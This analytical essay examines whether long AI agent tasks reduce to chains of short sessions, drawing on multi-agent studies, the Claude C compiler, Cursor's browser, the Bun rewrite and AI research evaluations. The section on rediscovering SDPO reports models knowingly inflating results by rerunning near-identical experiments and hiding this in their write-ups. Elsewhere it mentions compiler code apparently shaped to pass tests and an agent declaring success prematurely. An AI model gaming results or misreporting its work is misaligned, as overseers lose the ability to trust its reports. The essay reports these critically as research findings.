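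On web search, the researchers also mixed strong and weak models from the same company. For all three companies, teams with a weak manager and strong workers did better than teams with the roles reversed. This is encouraging for the reduction claim because it suggests that managing takes less ability than doing the pieces. But web search is easy to divide. If planning a large software project is as hard to split as Cotra suspects, a weak manager would be a much bigger problem there.

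### Whether better models need teams less

Kim and colleagues conclude that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. If this is right, teams should lose their advantage on any given task as models improve. The reasoning is that a strong agent leaves few errors for the others to correct, while the overhead of coordination remains.

The statistical support for this threshold is weaker than the paper suggests. The regression term that represents it, which combines the single agent's success rate with the number of agents, has a coefficient of −0.236 and a p-value of 0.004 in the ordinary analysis. But there were only six benchmarks, and the term is no longer significant at the 5% level after a correction for testing many terms at once. The result that survives the strictest checks is that success is higher on tasks where a single agent already does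 well, which doesn't show that teams stop helping.

Relative gains also shrink partly because success rates can't exceed 100%. An agent that succeeds 35% of the time can improve by 80%, but one that succeeds 60% of the time can improve by at most two thirds. The office tasks are an exception, because teams of equal agents still gained 5.6% when the single agent already succeeded 62.9% of the time.

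The evidence from later in 2026 concerns costs and failures more than success rates. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports how many tokens teams of different sizes used to develop applications. Tokens per agent were lowest at about eight agents. This sounds like a recommended team size, but the total kept rising as the team grew. A simple model shows how both can be true. Suppose the work itself takes W tokens and coordinating n agents takes d × n². Each agent then uses

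W/n + d × n

tokens, which is lowest when n is the square root of W/d. If that is eight, W equals 64d, and the team of eight uses 128d tokens in total, about twice as many as a single agent. The extra tokens may be worth it for the time saved or for a better result, but the minimum per agent can't settle that.

### How teams of agents fail

Cemri et al. (2025) studied 1,642 transcripts from seven multi-agent systems, which failed on 41% to 86.7% of their tasks. They sorted the failures into 14 types in three groups: poorly specified tasks or roles, misunderstandings between agents, and inadequate checking. For example, agents repeated completed steps, withheld information that another agent needed, or stopped before the task was done.

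Redesigning a system while keeping the same model improved performance by up to 15.6%. Organization therefore accounts for some of the failures, but many remained after the redesign. These results come from models of the GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 generation, and today's models may misunderstand each other less.

Communication between agents may not be the main problem in practice. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) maps failures reported on GitHub onto Cemri and Pan's 14 types. About 63% fell into categories with no counterpart there. The paper's wider classification covers trouble with building, connecting and maintaining agent systems. GitHub reports probably overstate the share of such trouble, since developers go there to report software faults and have less reason to report miscommunication between agents.

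*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,211 failed runs in which agents discussed a problem over several rounds. The failures came more often from the group not correcting a mistake or settling on the wrong answer than from isolated mistakes in the first round. Many emerged only after the agents had seen each other's responses. Sometimes one agent had the right answer and the majority suppressed it, which resembles the ignored evidence in the runs that Wang and colleagues analyzed. Adding agents can supply missing information, but it doesn't ensure that the group uses it.

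### How much comes from the scaffold

METR's measurements suggest that on tasks of up to several hours, most of the ability comes from the model rather than the scaffold. In early 2026, METR ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex, and neither model had a significantly longer time horizon than in METR's own simpler scaffolds. But METR's suite then had few tasks over eight hours, so these results provide little evidence about whether scaffolds help with work that takes days.

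Anthropic's later experiments were on larger projects. Rajasekaran built a three-agent successor to the November scaffold. A planner expands a request of one to four sentences into a full specification. A generator builds the app one feature at a time. An evaluator clicks through the running app, grades it and sends back anything below a set standard. Before each piece of work, the generator and the evaluator agree in writing on what will count as done, and one of these agreements had 27 criteria.

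The planner leaves detailed technical decisions to the agent that will write the code, because a mistake in the plan would spread to everything built on it. This is a different answer to Yan's problem of unstated decisions, since the planner doesn't have to foresee them all and the coding agent can make them together.

Anthropic tried this scaffold with Opus 4.5 on a request for a program that makes retro video games, and gave the same request to a single agent. The single agent's program looked reasonable, but its games didn't respond to the controls because the code connecting characters to the game was broken. The scaffold produced a working game and many more features, at over 20 times the cost. The comparison involved only one request, and the evaluator had also designed the scaffold. The same money would have paid for twenty single-agent attempts, from which the evaluator could have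 picked the best.

Rajasekaran simplified the scaffold as the models improved. The original needed resets because of Sonnet 4.5's context anxiety. Opus 4.5 mostly lacked it, so he dropped the resets and let one session run through the whole build, with summaries when it got too long. With Opus 4.6, released a few months later, he also stopped dividing the work into features. The new scaffold then built a music production program in about four hours for $124. The generator worked coherently for more than two of those hours without having its task split up.

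The planner was still useful, because without it the generator attempted a smaller program. The evaluator was also useful, though it now checked the work after the build instead of after every feature. It found that the record button didn't record anything and that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline. In this case, splitting the work became unnecessary while planning and checking still helped. The model improved mainly by handling a larger piece in one go, which is progress on long tasks but not evidence that they reduce to short ones.

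Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) argues that a scaffold encodes assumptions about what the model can't do alone, and that these go out of date as models improve. Rajasekaran found the evaluator worth its cost on tasks just beyond what the model did reliably alone, but not on easier ones. As the model improves, scaffolds remain useful, but for harder tasks.

Late-2026 models still seem to benefit from a good scaffold in some cases, as GPT-6 Astra did from Codex on one ExeWorldBench task. But OpenAI makes both and may have trained the model to work well in Codex, so the result doesn't show how much Codex would help another model.

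If a scaffold multiplies a model's time horizon by a fixed factor g, its value is easy to express in months of progress. At METR's latest doubling time, it is worth

3.6 × log2(g) months.

A scaffold that quadrupled the horizon would put a developer about seven months ahead, and a tenfold gain would put them a year ahead. On this view, scaffolds make long tasks possible somewhat sooner, but most of the growth in horizons still has to come from models.

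Stronger versions of the reduction claim predict instead that if any task splits into pieces the model can do, adding sessions should extend the horizon much further, and the scaffold's advantage over a single session should keep growing as tasks get longer. Rajasekaran's experiments fit the first prediction better, but they lasted hours, and he had no reason to test weeks-long work. The best test would be to run one model with and without a scaffold on tasks of increasing length. The nearest substitutes so far are a few much larger projects, including a C compiler and a web browser, that developers built with many agent sessions.

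## Large software projects built from short agent sessions

In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, which Anthropic published in February 2026, Nicholas Carlini describes how 16 AI agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler for the language C almost entirely by themselves. A compiler turns source code into instructions a processor can run. The agents had no internet access and used nearly 2,000 sessions over two weeks, and the work cost just under $20,000. The finished compiler has 100,000 lines of code and can compile the Linux kernel (the core of that operating system), the database SQLite and the game Doom.

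Sixteen agents working around the clock for two weeks would total 5,376 hours, so the average session lasted less than three hours. Ryan Greenblatt thinks the compiler represents roughly a year of work for one person, while a commenter who disagreed with him would say only that it was more than a month. These estimates range from about 170 to 2,000 hours, so the average session did work that would take an engineer between five minutes and an hour. METR's 50% horizon for Opus 4.6, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, was about 12 hours. The whole project was therefore about 14 to 170 times that long, which looks like strong support for the claim that long tasks reduce to chains of short ones.

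### How tests divided the work

Carlini's scaffold had no managing agent. Each of the 16 agents repeated the same cycle:

1. The agent claims a task by putting a small file in a shared folder. If another agent has already claimed it, Git forces the second one to choose something else.
2. It does the task, merges its code with the other agents' changes and deletes the file.
3. The scaffold starts a new session with an empty context window.

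Agents could choose their own tasks because they could see from failing tests what was missing. Public test suites for C compilers contain many small, independent programs, so each agent could pick a different one that didn't work yet. Carlini spent most of his effort on these tests and on how they reported results. The tests printed only a few lines, to save space in the context window. A fast mode ran 1% or 10% of the tests. Each agent ran the same sample every time, so it could spot what it had broken, and the samples differed between agents so that the group still covered everything.

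This stopped working when the agents reached the Linux kernel. The kernel either runs or doesn't, so all 16 agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes. Carlini solved this with a test that compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC, the standard open-source C compiler, and a random remainder with the new compiler. If the kernel failed, the fault was in the files compiled with the new compiler, and the agent could narrow it down further. This version of the kernel has 2,844 C files in its default setup, so halving the set of possible files each time would isolate one faulty file in about 12 builds. Some faults appeared only when the new compiler handled both files in a particular pair, and the agents had to search for those pairs separately.

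GCC made each part of the kernel checkable without the others, as the clicks did for Simon's safe. Carlini, not the agents, thought of using it this way, and until he did, sixteen agents were no better than one. If planning counts as a piece of the project, a person did at least one important piece.

### What the compiler lacks

Late in the project, new features and fixes often broke things that had worked before. Suppose a program has N faults, and each fix introduces b new ones on average. The total number of fixes is then

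N + bN + b²N + … = N / (1 − b).

At b = 0.1, the agents need 11% more fixes than there were faults at the start. They need twice as many fixes as initial faults at b = 0.5 and ten times as many at b = 0.9, and they never finish if b is 1 or more. Carlini added a check that rejected changes that broke existing tests, which lowers b for whatever the tests cover. He still couldn't get the agents past several limitations, and concluded that the compiler had nearly reached the limits of what Opus 4.6 could do.

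One part of Linux's startup code has to fit into 32 kilobytes, and the new compiler's version took over 60, so GCC compiles that part. The compiler's own assembler and linker, which turn its output into a finished program, were still buggy. Carlini also found that programs built with the new compiler ran slower than those built with GCC, even with all of GCC's optimizations turned off.

*CCC vs GCC* (2026), an independent benchmark from three days later, found that the compiler compiled all 2,844 kernel files without an error, but linking them into one program produced 40,784 errors. Carlini had reported a kernel that boots, so the two may have used different settings or versions. SQLite built with the compiler gave correct answers but took 2 hours and 6 minutes on a test that took 10.3 seconds when built with GCC with optimization turned off, or 737 times as long.

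Nearly all of that time went on a single query, which took 7,432 seconds instead of 0.047. Without it, the slowdown would have been roughly tenfold. The program was probably taking far more steps than it should on that query, perhaps because of a compiler bug that left the answers intact. The benchmark attributes the slow query to poor use of the processor's fastest storage, but that makes each step only about four times slower, so it can't fully explain a 158,000-fold slowdown. On another program, Gnanasekaran, in *Benchmarking Claude C Compiler*, found that the compiler's output ran 12% faster than unoptimized GCC's and 2.76 times slower than optimized GCC's.

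Chris Lattner, who created LLVM, the main alternative to GCC, reviewed the code in *The Claude C Compiler* (2026). He considered the compiler a milestone and compared it to what a strong undergraduate team might build early in a project. The overall structure was competent and appeared almost complete in the first major commit (a saved set of changes). But several choices looked designed to pass tests, and he doubted that the compiler would work well beyond its test suite.

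Other people soon found faults in the compiler. The sample program in its instructions failed on fresh installations of two common versions of Linux, because the compiler didn't look for some standard files in the right place. Chips and Cheese's *Embracing AI with Claude's C Compiler*, a satirical review, shows the compiler accepting code that GCC rejects for mismatched types. A test suite of only valid programs can't reveal that fault.

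### Cursor's browser

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, had published a larger experiment in January. Wilson Lin reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that agents worked on a web browser for close to a week and wrote over a million lines of code. About 2,000 agents were running at the peak, according to an interview with Lin (Willison 2026, *Wilson Lin on FastRender*). Once a run had started, people could stop it but not steer it.

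Lin had to try several ways of organizing the agents, which he describes in *Towards self-driving codebases*:

| Arrangement | What happened |
|---|---|
| One agent with a long plan, told to keep going | It lost track of the work and announced success far too early |
| Equals who claimed tasks in a shared file | Twenty agents got as much done as one to three, and none took on the hard problems |
| A planner, a lead agent, workers and a judge | Coordination improved, but each round waited for the slowest worker and the plan couldn't change in the meantime |
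| One lead agent that planned and managed continuously | It had too many roles, and began to sleep at random, do the work itself or declare the job finished |
| Planners who appoint sub-planners, with separate workers | It ran for about a week without intervention |

In the last arrangement, planners write no code and workers see only their own task. A finished worker sends its planner one report, including any concerns and departures from the plan, and the planner can then change course. Groups in the crowd-work experiments also did better when they could revise how the work was divided. Carlini's agents managed without planners, probably because the compiler tests already divided the work for them. The browser agents had web standards to read and screenshots to compare, but no similar list of failing tests to pick from.

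Lin also removed two kinds of quality control. The first was a single agent that reviewed and merged all the work, which became a bottleneck for hundreds of workers. The second was a rule that every commit be free of errors. This was worse, because one typo could halt the whole system while many agents rushed to fix it. Lin let small errors through and found that their number stayed roughly constant as other agents fixed them, which means that b in the formula above stayed below one.

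In *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence*, embedding-shapes (2026) describes trying to build Cursor's published browser code, getting 34 errors, and finding no version that compiled among the last 100 commits. Cursor fixed the build within days. Simon Willison (2026) then got the browser running and reported, in a note on *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, that pages were legible and mostly correct, with some obvious faults, such as a huge plus sign near Google's search button.

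The design may be a more serious problem than the errors. A maintainer of Servo, another browser engine, thought the design could never support a real browser engine. Lin writes that the first simple version had an architecture that couldn't grow into a full browser, and he blames his initial instructions. But a later run reorganized the code into many packages, and the agents recovered from a badly broken state in a few days.

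A million lines is also poor evidence of how much work a basic browser takes. *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch* (Willison, 2026) describes how embedding-shapes later built one in three days with a single agent and 20,000 lines of code. A person directed that agent throughout, so the project doesn't show that one agent could have done the job alone, but it does make the length of Cursor's run harder to interpret. Bill Chen, an engineer at OpenAI, told Fortune (2026) that the length of task an AI can complete autonomously and coherently is a very good indicator of how intelligent and general it is. But Cursor's run lasted a week partly because Lin found a better way to organize the agents, and partly because the agents wrote far more code than the job needed.

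### SQLite and Bun

Critics of the compiler suspected that agents build whatever passes the tests they can see. Lin's *Agent swarms and the new model economics* describes a project from the summer of 2026 that addressed this suspicion. Cursor gave its agents the 835-page SQLite manual and asked them to write the database in Rust, with no internet access and no copy of SQLite or its source code. Cursor graded the result on millions of queries with known answers, and never told the agents that this test suite existed.

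Cursor ran its January system and a redesigned one on this task with the same models. After four hours, the new system had passed 73% to 85% of the suite, depending on the models, and the old one had passed 11% to 77%. Every version of the new system later reached 100%, at a cost of $1,339 to $10,565.

The new system's main advantage was keeping the design consistent. In one run of the old system, different planners had unknowingly built the same components in different ways, and the code ended up with three separate SQL packages. In the new system, planners were responsible for design decisions and recorded them in shared documents, and the code that depended on those decisions linked to the documents. With one pair of models, both systems eventually passed the whole test suite, so their final scores did not reflect that the old one needed 64,305 lines of code and the new one 9,908.

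The agents also kept a shared guide for new sessions, with a strict limit on its length. In February, kiankyars (2026) had used a team of agents to build a smaller SQLite-like engine, and found that the project's notes became enormous.

The hidden suite makes it much less likely that the agents wrote code only to pass the tests. But SQLite's source code is public, so it was probably in the models' training data. The suite also checks only whether queries return the right results, so it provides little evidence about speed or what happens when the power fails during a write.

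The other project is a new version of Bun, a program for running JavaScript code that people rely on. Bun was 535,496 lines in the language Zig, and its creator, Sumner, wanted it in Rust, which prevents many memory errors. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), he estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year. In May, up to 64 Claude agents rewrote it in 11 days at a cost of around $165,000. Anthropic, which had acquired Bun, gave Sumner an unreleased version of Claude Fable 5 for much of the work.

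Sumner spent about three hours working out with Claude how to translate Zig patterns into Rust, and tried the resulting guide on three files before starting on all 1,448. For each file, one agent wrote the translation and two others looked for mistakes. The reviewers saw only the changes, not the translating agent's reasoning. Sumner watched the process for most of the 11 days and changed the instructions when something went wrong, such as when agents kept undoing each other's work with Git commands.

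The new version passed Bun's whole test suite, which makes over a million checks, before Sumner adopted it. It still had 19 known regressions, things that used to work and no longer did. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, a line inside a check ran in every Zig build, but Rust removes such checks from the version that users get, so the line no longer ran there. The team has fixed all 19. The coding tool Claude Code has used the new Bun since June, and Willison (2026) notes that barely anyone noticed.

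### Greenblatt's estimate and Christiano's reading

By April, Greenblatt had seen enough projects like the compiler to revise his forecasts. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, he tentatively put the 50% horizon between a month and several years for software tasks that are easy and cheap to check and need few new ideas. This assumes the AI may spend about as much as a person would cost. The estimate is around 20 times the horizon on METR's suite. He had expected a factor of four, and thought well over 100 was plausible. Twenty times Opus 4.6's 12 hours is 240 hours, or about six working weeks, which is at the low end of his range. He thought the 90% horizon was much shorter.

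Greenblatt's explanation is that an agent can write its own test suite for such a task and then keep improving the program against it. A bad decision rarely ruins the project, because a test eventually fails and a later session fixes the problem. If agents notice and repair their mistakes often enough, a longer project takes more work but isn't much more likely to fail. In the formula for repairs, agents can finish a project of any size once b is below one. A small improvement in a model could then extend its horizon enormously, and Greenblatt believes this had already begun for these tasks.

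Easy checking also helps developers train models, since they can reward correct solutions automatically. Greenblatt thinks it helps more while the agent is working. In his view, AI does much worse on tasks that a developer can check but the agent can't, and performance drops by a smaller amount from there to tasks that nobody can easily check.

Greenblatt's evidence includes two projects he ran himself, each of which he thinks would take 3 to 30 person-years. With an hour or two of written guidance from him, agents did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on them. He doesn't identify the projects, so outsiders can't check this. The code was poor, and the agents tended to stop before trying anything difficult. He suspected that 15 minutes of human advice a day would have helped a lot.

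Christiano accepted the evidence but doubted that it showed competence at months-long work. He thought a very large team of people, each with little context and only a few days, could also have done these projects. When a test fails, a newcomer can see from the original program what should happen, and the other tests show whether the fix broke anything. He expected such a team to make many mistakes wherever there were no tests and to leave code that is hard to maintain, and he saw roughly this pattern in what AI agents had built. The compiler fits his description well, and Bun fits it to some extent, although 19 regressions is few for a million lines.

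If his estimate of a decomposed horizon of a few days to a week is right, agents do well on these projects mainly because the projects are easy to delegate to strangers. Agents should then do less well on equally long work that is hard to delegate in this way.

Greenblatt broadly agreed, and said that his own scaffold mostly just splits up tasks. His main objection was about cost. Christiano had imagined an unlimited supply of workers, whereas Greenblatt was considering AI budgets of 1% to 100% of what a person would cost, which is why he proposed capping the human relay's labor too, at about 100 times the normal amount. Christiano replied that the relay probably wouldn't be much slower on these particular tasks, even with fairly short stints. Neither had tried it. Hiring a few dozen programmers for two days each to continue the compiler would test this fairly directly.

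Greenblatt pointed out that agents with a decomposed horizon of one week could already speed up AI research considerably, if enough of that research can be split. Christiano agreed that the effects could be large, but expected this kind of AI to be weaker at learning on the job and to need close human involvement for longer.

### Why the 90% horizon is so much shorter

Greenblatt forecast a 50% horizon of years to decades for the end of 2026, but a 90% horizon of only hours or days. One commenter found this gap puzzling. In a chain of easy steps with a constant rate of uncaught errors, the 50% horizon is ln(0.5)/ln(0.9), or about 6.6, times the 90% horizon. An AI with a 50% horizon of one working year would then have a 90% horizon of nearly eight weeks.

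The commenter suggested that some tasks contain a hidden step that requires a new idea or good judgment, and that the AI fails at every such step. Longer tasks are only slightly more likely to contain one. Suppose that 10% of one-day tasks contain a hidden step, that this share rises by 5 percentage points with each doubling of task length, and that the AI succeeds at everything else. The 90% horizon is then 8 hours. After eight doublings, half of all tasks contain a hidden step, so the 50% horizon is 2,048 hours, or about a year of work. These numbers are invented, but they show that a gap this large between the 90% and 50% horizons doesn't require unusual assumptions.

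Greenblatt agreed that some of the tasks have a part that is hard for AI. He added that nearly every task needs some judgment, so tasks differ in how much they need. On METR's suite, GPT-5 always succeeded on some tasks of a given length and always failed on others, which is consistent with this view.

More sessions, retries and tests help against slips but not against a step that no session can do. The 50% horizon can be very long just because half of the tasks contain no such step. A few impressive projects are also weak evidence of reliability, because developers tend to publish the attempts that worked, and someone about to hand a new project to agents often can't tell whether it contains a difficult step.

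### Maintenance, unclear goals and original design

The compiler and Bun projects are strong evidence that short sessions can add up to at least a month of an engineer's work, if the goal is precise and the agents can test their progress. Most of what engineers do over a month has less precise goals or is harder to test.

Bun is the only one of the four projects with real evidence about maintenance. It has run in a widely used product for months, and the team has continued to repair and improve it. But the agents preserved a design that people had developed over five years so that the team could still maintain the code. The compiler is less encouraging, since it became harder to change after only two weeks.

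The goals were also unusually clear. A C compiler has to do what GCC does, and SQLite's manual specifies how it should behave. Even with the browser, where public standards describe most of the behavior, vague instructions caused trouble. When agents were told to implement the standards, they spent their time on features that hardly any website uses, and they neglected speed until Lin imposed time limits. A client who doesn't yet know what the product should do would leave far more undecided.

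None of the projects needed an original design. Lattner saw nothing novel in the compiler and thought the agents had drawn heavily on what the model had learned from LLVM and GCC. This may be why the compiler's basic structure appeared so early. An engineer might take weeks to design a new kind of compiler, but a model that has learned the standard design can reproduce it in one session. The largest piece of the project may have been a short task only because other people had worked out the design decades earlier.

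Greenblatt's tests offer a rough comparison. Agents did months of useful work on his two software projects. He also gave the same setup an AI research task. Like the software projects, it was easy to check, but the existing solution was already well optimized and progress depended on finding good ideas. The agents spent most of their time on small adjustments and made about as much progress as a strong professional would in a few days to a little over a week.

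## Work that depends on understanding built up over months

Critics of the claim that long tasks reduce to chains of short ones expect more failures like the one on Greenblatt's research task. They think people's good ideas about a problem come mainly from the weeks or months they have spent getting to understand it, and a new session starts without that understanding.

### The lidar designer

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI alignment, gave an example from his own career in a 2023 discussion with Ngo about t-AGI. He had worked on the early design of an unusual kind of lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. He spent a month or two puzzling over how to think about the device and estimate its performance, and ended up with a large set of connected concepts that applied only to it. If someone suggested a laser with a lower peak power, he could immediately list the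 good and bad effects and some ways to deal with the bad ones, even if nobody had raised the question before. A newcomer couldn't have done this, and there was nothing similar on the internet to learn from.

Byrnes compared this with summarizing a 10,000-page book, which would also take a person about a month. He thought AI might soon be able to write the summary, but he expected that language models would still be unable to do a month of original lidar research without fundamentally new algorithms. One reason was that a model can do things with knowledge from its training that it can't do with text in its context window. He pointed out that no such text would make GPT-2 as capable as its successor, GPT-3.

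Ngo replied that the month of research is itself the task, so an AI would have to be a 1-month AGI to match it. It would be unfair to test an AI only on the specific questions this expert had been studying. He also thought that Byrnes underrated the task of summarizing a book. An expert with a month would work out how the book's ideas relate to each other, and Ngo expected AI to take much longer to match that than to write a passable summary.

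This answers Byrnes on the definition of t-AGI, but it leaves open whether a chain of short sessions could do the month of research. Suppose a newcomer with the designer's best notes needs 20 hours to reach the designer's level of understanding. A relay of newcomers who each work for less than 20 hours then can't do any work that depends on this understanding, even if only a series of five-minute decisions remains. The decomposed horizon is therefore at least 20 hours.

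Catching up may take much less time than the original design work did. A physics student can learn in a semester what physicists needed decades to work out. But textbook authors have finished theories to explain, and they know from generations of students what people find confusing. A designer in the third week of a project has half-formed concepts and little reason to write most of them down. Greenblatt observes that AI models are very good at loading the state of a project from a written description, which is encouraging, but this ability helps only with what somebody has managed to describe.

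### Learning on the job

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made a related argument about ordinary jobs in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (June 2025). He argued that employees are valuable mainly because they build up context, examine their own failures and pick up small improvements as they work, and that language models don't get better at a job in this way. He compared using them to teaching the saxophone to a series of students. Each student has to leave after the first mistake, and the next reads a description of what went wrong before trying to play. Patel thought nobody would learn the saxophone like this, however good the instructions were.

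The students are in the same position as sessions that pass on notes. The analogy probably exaggerates the difficulty for office work, where people can put more of what they learn into words, such as which client dislikes long emails. But written lessons didn't help in an experiment that Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) cite in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*. The research group Epoch AI had Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro play a complex board game repeatedly and let them write down what they learned. The models hadn't improved even after 30 trials. That is only one game, but it suited note-taking, since the rules stayed the same and each trial gave clear feedback.

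In November 2026, Patel wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that he now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. A major reason for the change was how quickly AI had advanced in mathematics.

Mathematics is only indirect evidence about learning on the job, because a theorem doesn't depend on the habits of a particular client or team. The earlier argument could still be right about current models but matter less for the dates, because if AI comes to match the best AI researchers, it might find a way for models to keep learning.

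### Three properties that research tends to combine

Research seems like a natural test of Byrnes's objection, but when a chain of sessions fails at it, the cause could be any of three properties:

- The work may be hard to split, so that whoever does one part has to understand the others.
- It may be hard to check, so that nobody can tell quickly and cheaply whether the work so far is any good.
- It may need new ideas, because known methods aren't enough even when someone applies them well.

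A task can have one of these properties without the others. Crafting an item in Minecraft was hard to split among agents, although the recipe was known and success was easy to see. A report on a company's strategy may split neatly into chapters, but its quality is hard to check. The Muon optimizer was a new idea, but its benefit was easy to measure in training time.

A long task is direct evidence against the reduction claim only if it is hard to split into short tasks. A task can also be hard because the agent has no way to check its work, but that agent might do just as badly in one unbroken month-long session as in a chain of short ones.

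### Rediscovering a training method

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's test of whether models can find a method that is new to them when its benefit is measurable. The target was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor Claude Fable 5 had seen the SDPO paper. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours and a strong existing method to beat, but no internet access. The models had to come up with ideas, implement them, analyze the results and decide what to try next.

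GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but it made training much slower, and adjusting for this lowers the figure to 15%. Even this gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods that Sol had access to. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both models also inflated their results by rerunning nearly identical training runs and keeping the best scores. If random variation between runs has a standard deviation of σ, the best of five runs will be about 1.2σ above the average, and the best of ten about 1.5σ, even if the method does nothing. The models' reasoning showed that they knew this would mislead. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them. In a chain of sessions, a managing agent that read only these write-ups would have based later work on a gain that didn't exist.

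Epoch also tested models that already knew about SDPO, and none matched the original paper, so a missing idea is not the whole explanation. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly reimplementing SDPO. Fable 5.1 tried to implement it, got several bad results and gave up. Researchers often have to keep working on an idea that fails at first, which requires some understanding of why it ought to work.

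### Shadowing two unpublished papers

Kirgis and colleagues gave agents questions whose answers are much harder to check. In what they call a shadow evaluation, an agent works on the central question of a good paper that isn't public yet, so it can't look up the answer. The paper's authors, who have spent months on the same problem, then grade the result as if they were reviewing it for a leading conference.

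They used two papers, one on the structure of the personas that language models adopt and how to control them, and one on detecting when new data differs from the data a tabular model normally handles. The agent, Claude Opus 4.8 in a scaffold called OpenClaw, had six days, $3,000 for model usage, and separate GPU credits. It could delegate to helper agents and send drafts to several AI reviewers.

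The agents reviewed the literature and did all the engineering without human help, including debugging rented GPUs and running hundreds of experiments. Nine of eleven collaborators who answered a survey beforehand had expected them to get stuck in a loop of errors. Despite the agents' engineering work, the authors clearly rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

The authors found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early approaches. The finding most relevant to Byrnes's objection is that the authors had developed their ideas over months, whereas the agents' ideas narrowed as they worked. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other tried six approaches, rejected all of them within 14 hours, and then set out to argue that no such detector could work.

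The agents rejected these ideas after small experiments that could easily have missed a real effect. If a sound approach passes a small test only 30% of the time, an agent that tests it once will wrongly drop it 70% of the time. A bug in a compiler eventually makes some test fail, but nothing later in the project reveals that a sound approach was dropped.

The AI reviewers raised many of the same objections as the human experts, and the agents' own review process never accepted a draft in fifteen rounds of revision. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They could have started over with helpers whose context didn't include the failed approaches, but they rarely did. Splitting work into fresh sessions makes it easier to escape earlier mistakes, but some agent still has to recognize that the project needs a new start.

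A bug forced the scaffold to restart the agent's session 14 times in one run and five times in the other, and each restart lost some of the context the agent had built up. The researchers saw the same kinds of failure in both runs and no real difference in quality, although the paper from the run with more restarts scored one point lower. This is slight evidence that lost context wasn't the main problem, since the difference should perhaps have been larger if it were. But the two runs were on different questions, and both agents may have had little understanding to lose.

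Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second question with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex and saw nearly all the same failures. Two questions are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. Members of the core team disclose that they were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into superintelligence. The human authors also had more time and computing power than the agents, but the agents running Opus 4.8 left more than half of their $3,000 budget unspent.

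### Choosing experiments better than experts

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) reports a much better result for AI on one part of research, deciding what experiment to run next and what to conclude from it. The benchmark has eight machine-learning tasks, such as choosing training data or making a model resist adversarial prompts. One agent, the Researcher, describes experiments but writes no code. Another, the Coder, implements them and reports the results. Each run ends after 40 hours of computing on one H100 (an AI chip) or 120 hours of real time.

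For comparison, 24 human experts took the Researcher's place, with the same Coder and the same budgets. At least two attempted each task, and Jaffe and Sherburn used the best human attempt. They measured efficiency as

compute multiplier = expert's GPU-hours / model's GPU-hours to reach the same score.

If an expert took 40 hours to reach their final score and a model reached it in 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 achieved a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37, at about a thirtieth of the experts' cost. The multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

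Final scores have grown much more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months. Both trends can hold because scores usually rise quickly at first and then level off. A slightly better model may reach the expert's score in half the time but end up only a little above it.

TasteVal is unusually relevant to the reduction claim because Jaffe and Sherburn also tested whether separating the Researcher from the Coder hurt performance. Opus 4.8 scored 0.84 as a Researcher working through a Coder and 0.80 when one agent did everything, a difference well within the margin of error. The divided version cost almost twice as much, but the results suggest that someone can direct machine-learning experiments without seeing the code. That is a better result than Wentworth's example of the business owner and the lawyer would predict.

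The experts had relevant research experience but were new to the specific problem, and they spent 4 to 16 hours reading about the field before they began. TasteVal therefore compares a model's general knowledge of machine learning with an expert's, not with the understanding someone gains from working on one problem for months, which is the kind of expertise Byrnes described.

The tasks didn't call for very original ideas either. A model classified the human submissions and 540 of the AI submissions by how much they departed from published work. It found no submission in either group with an important component that was new to the literature. The experts had combined known components in 72% of the human submissions and changed the structure of a known component in 8%.

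Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately made the tasks easy to check, so they also tried four of them without the scoring function, the scores or the validation data. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. If the estimate is right, the loss is about one doubling, or three months of progress at the recent rate. The models partly made up for the missing scores by building their own tests, which is harder to do for qualities such as whether a research paper is interesting.

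### Judging what is worth doing

METR's November evaluations, by Kinniment and colleagues, included tasks that depend on this sort of judgment. Newsroom America, summarizing a report in MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. Newer models such as Opus 5.5 reached what METR calls "borderline above the bar" on this task, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

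An experienced researcher can presumably sketch an evaluation in much less than a month, so task length probably doesn't explain these failures. The models may lack knowledge that METR's staff have built up over years, such as which evaluations turned out to be uninformative. But they may also have had little training on work that no program can grade.

METR's tests of individual models show a similar pattern. In June, METR (2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 solved some software tasks that no public model had solved in its earlier tests. But on a more open-ended research task, the model made poor choices about which measures of success and which information to prioritize. Its successor, Mythos 5.2, did substantially better than Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results, but METR (2026) still thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development.

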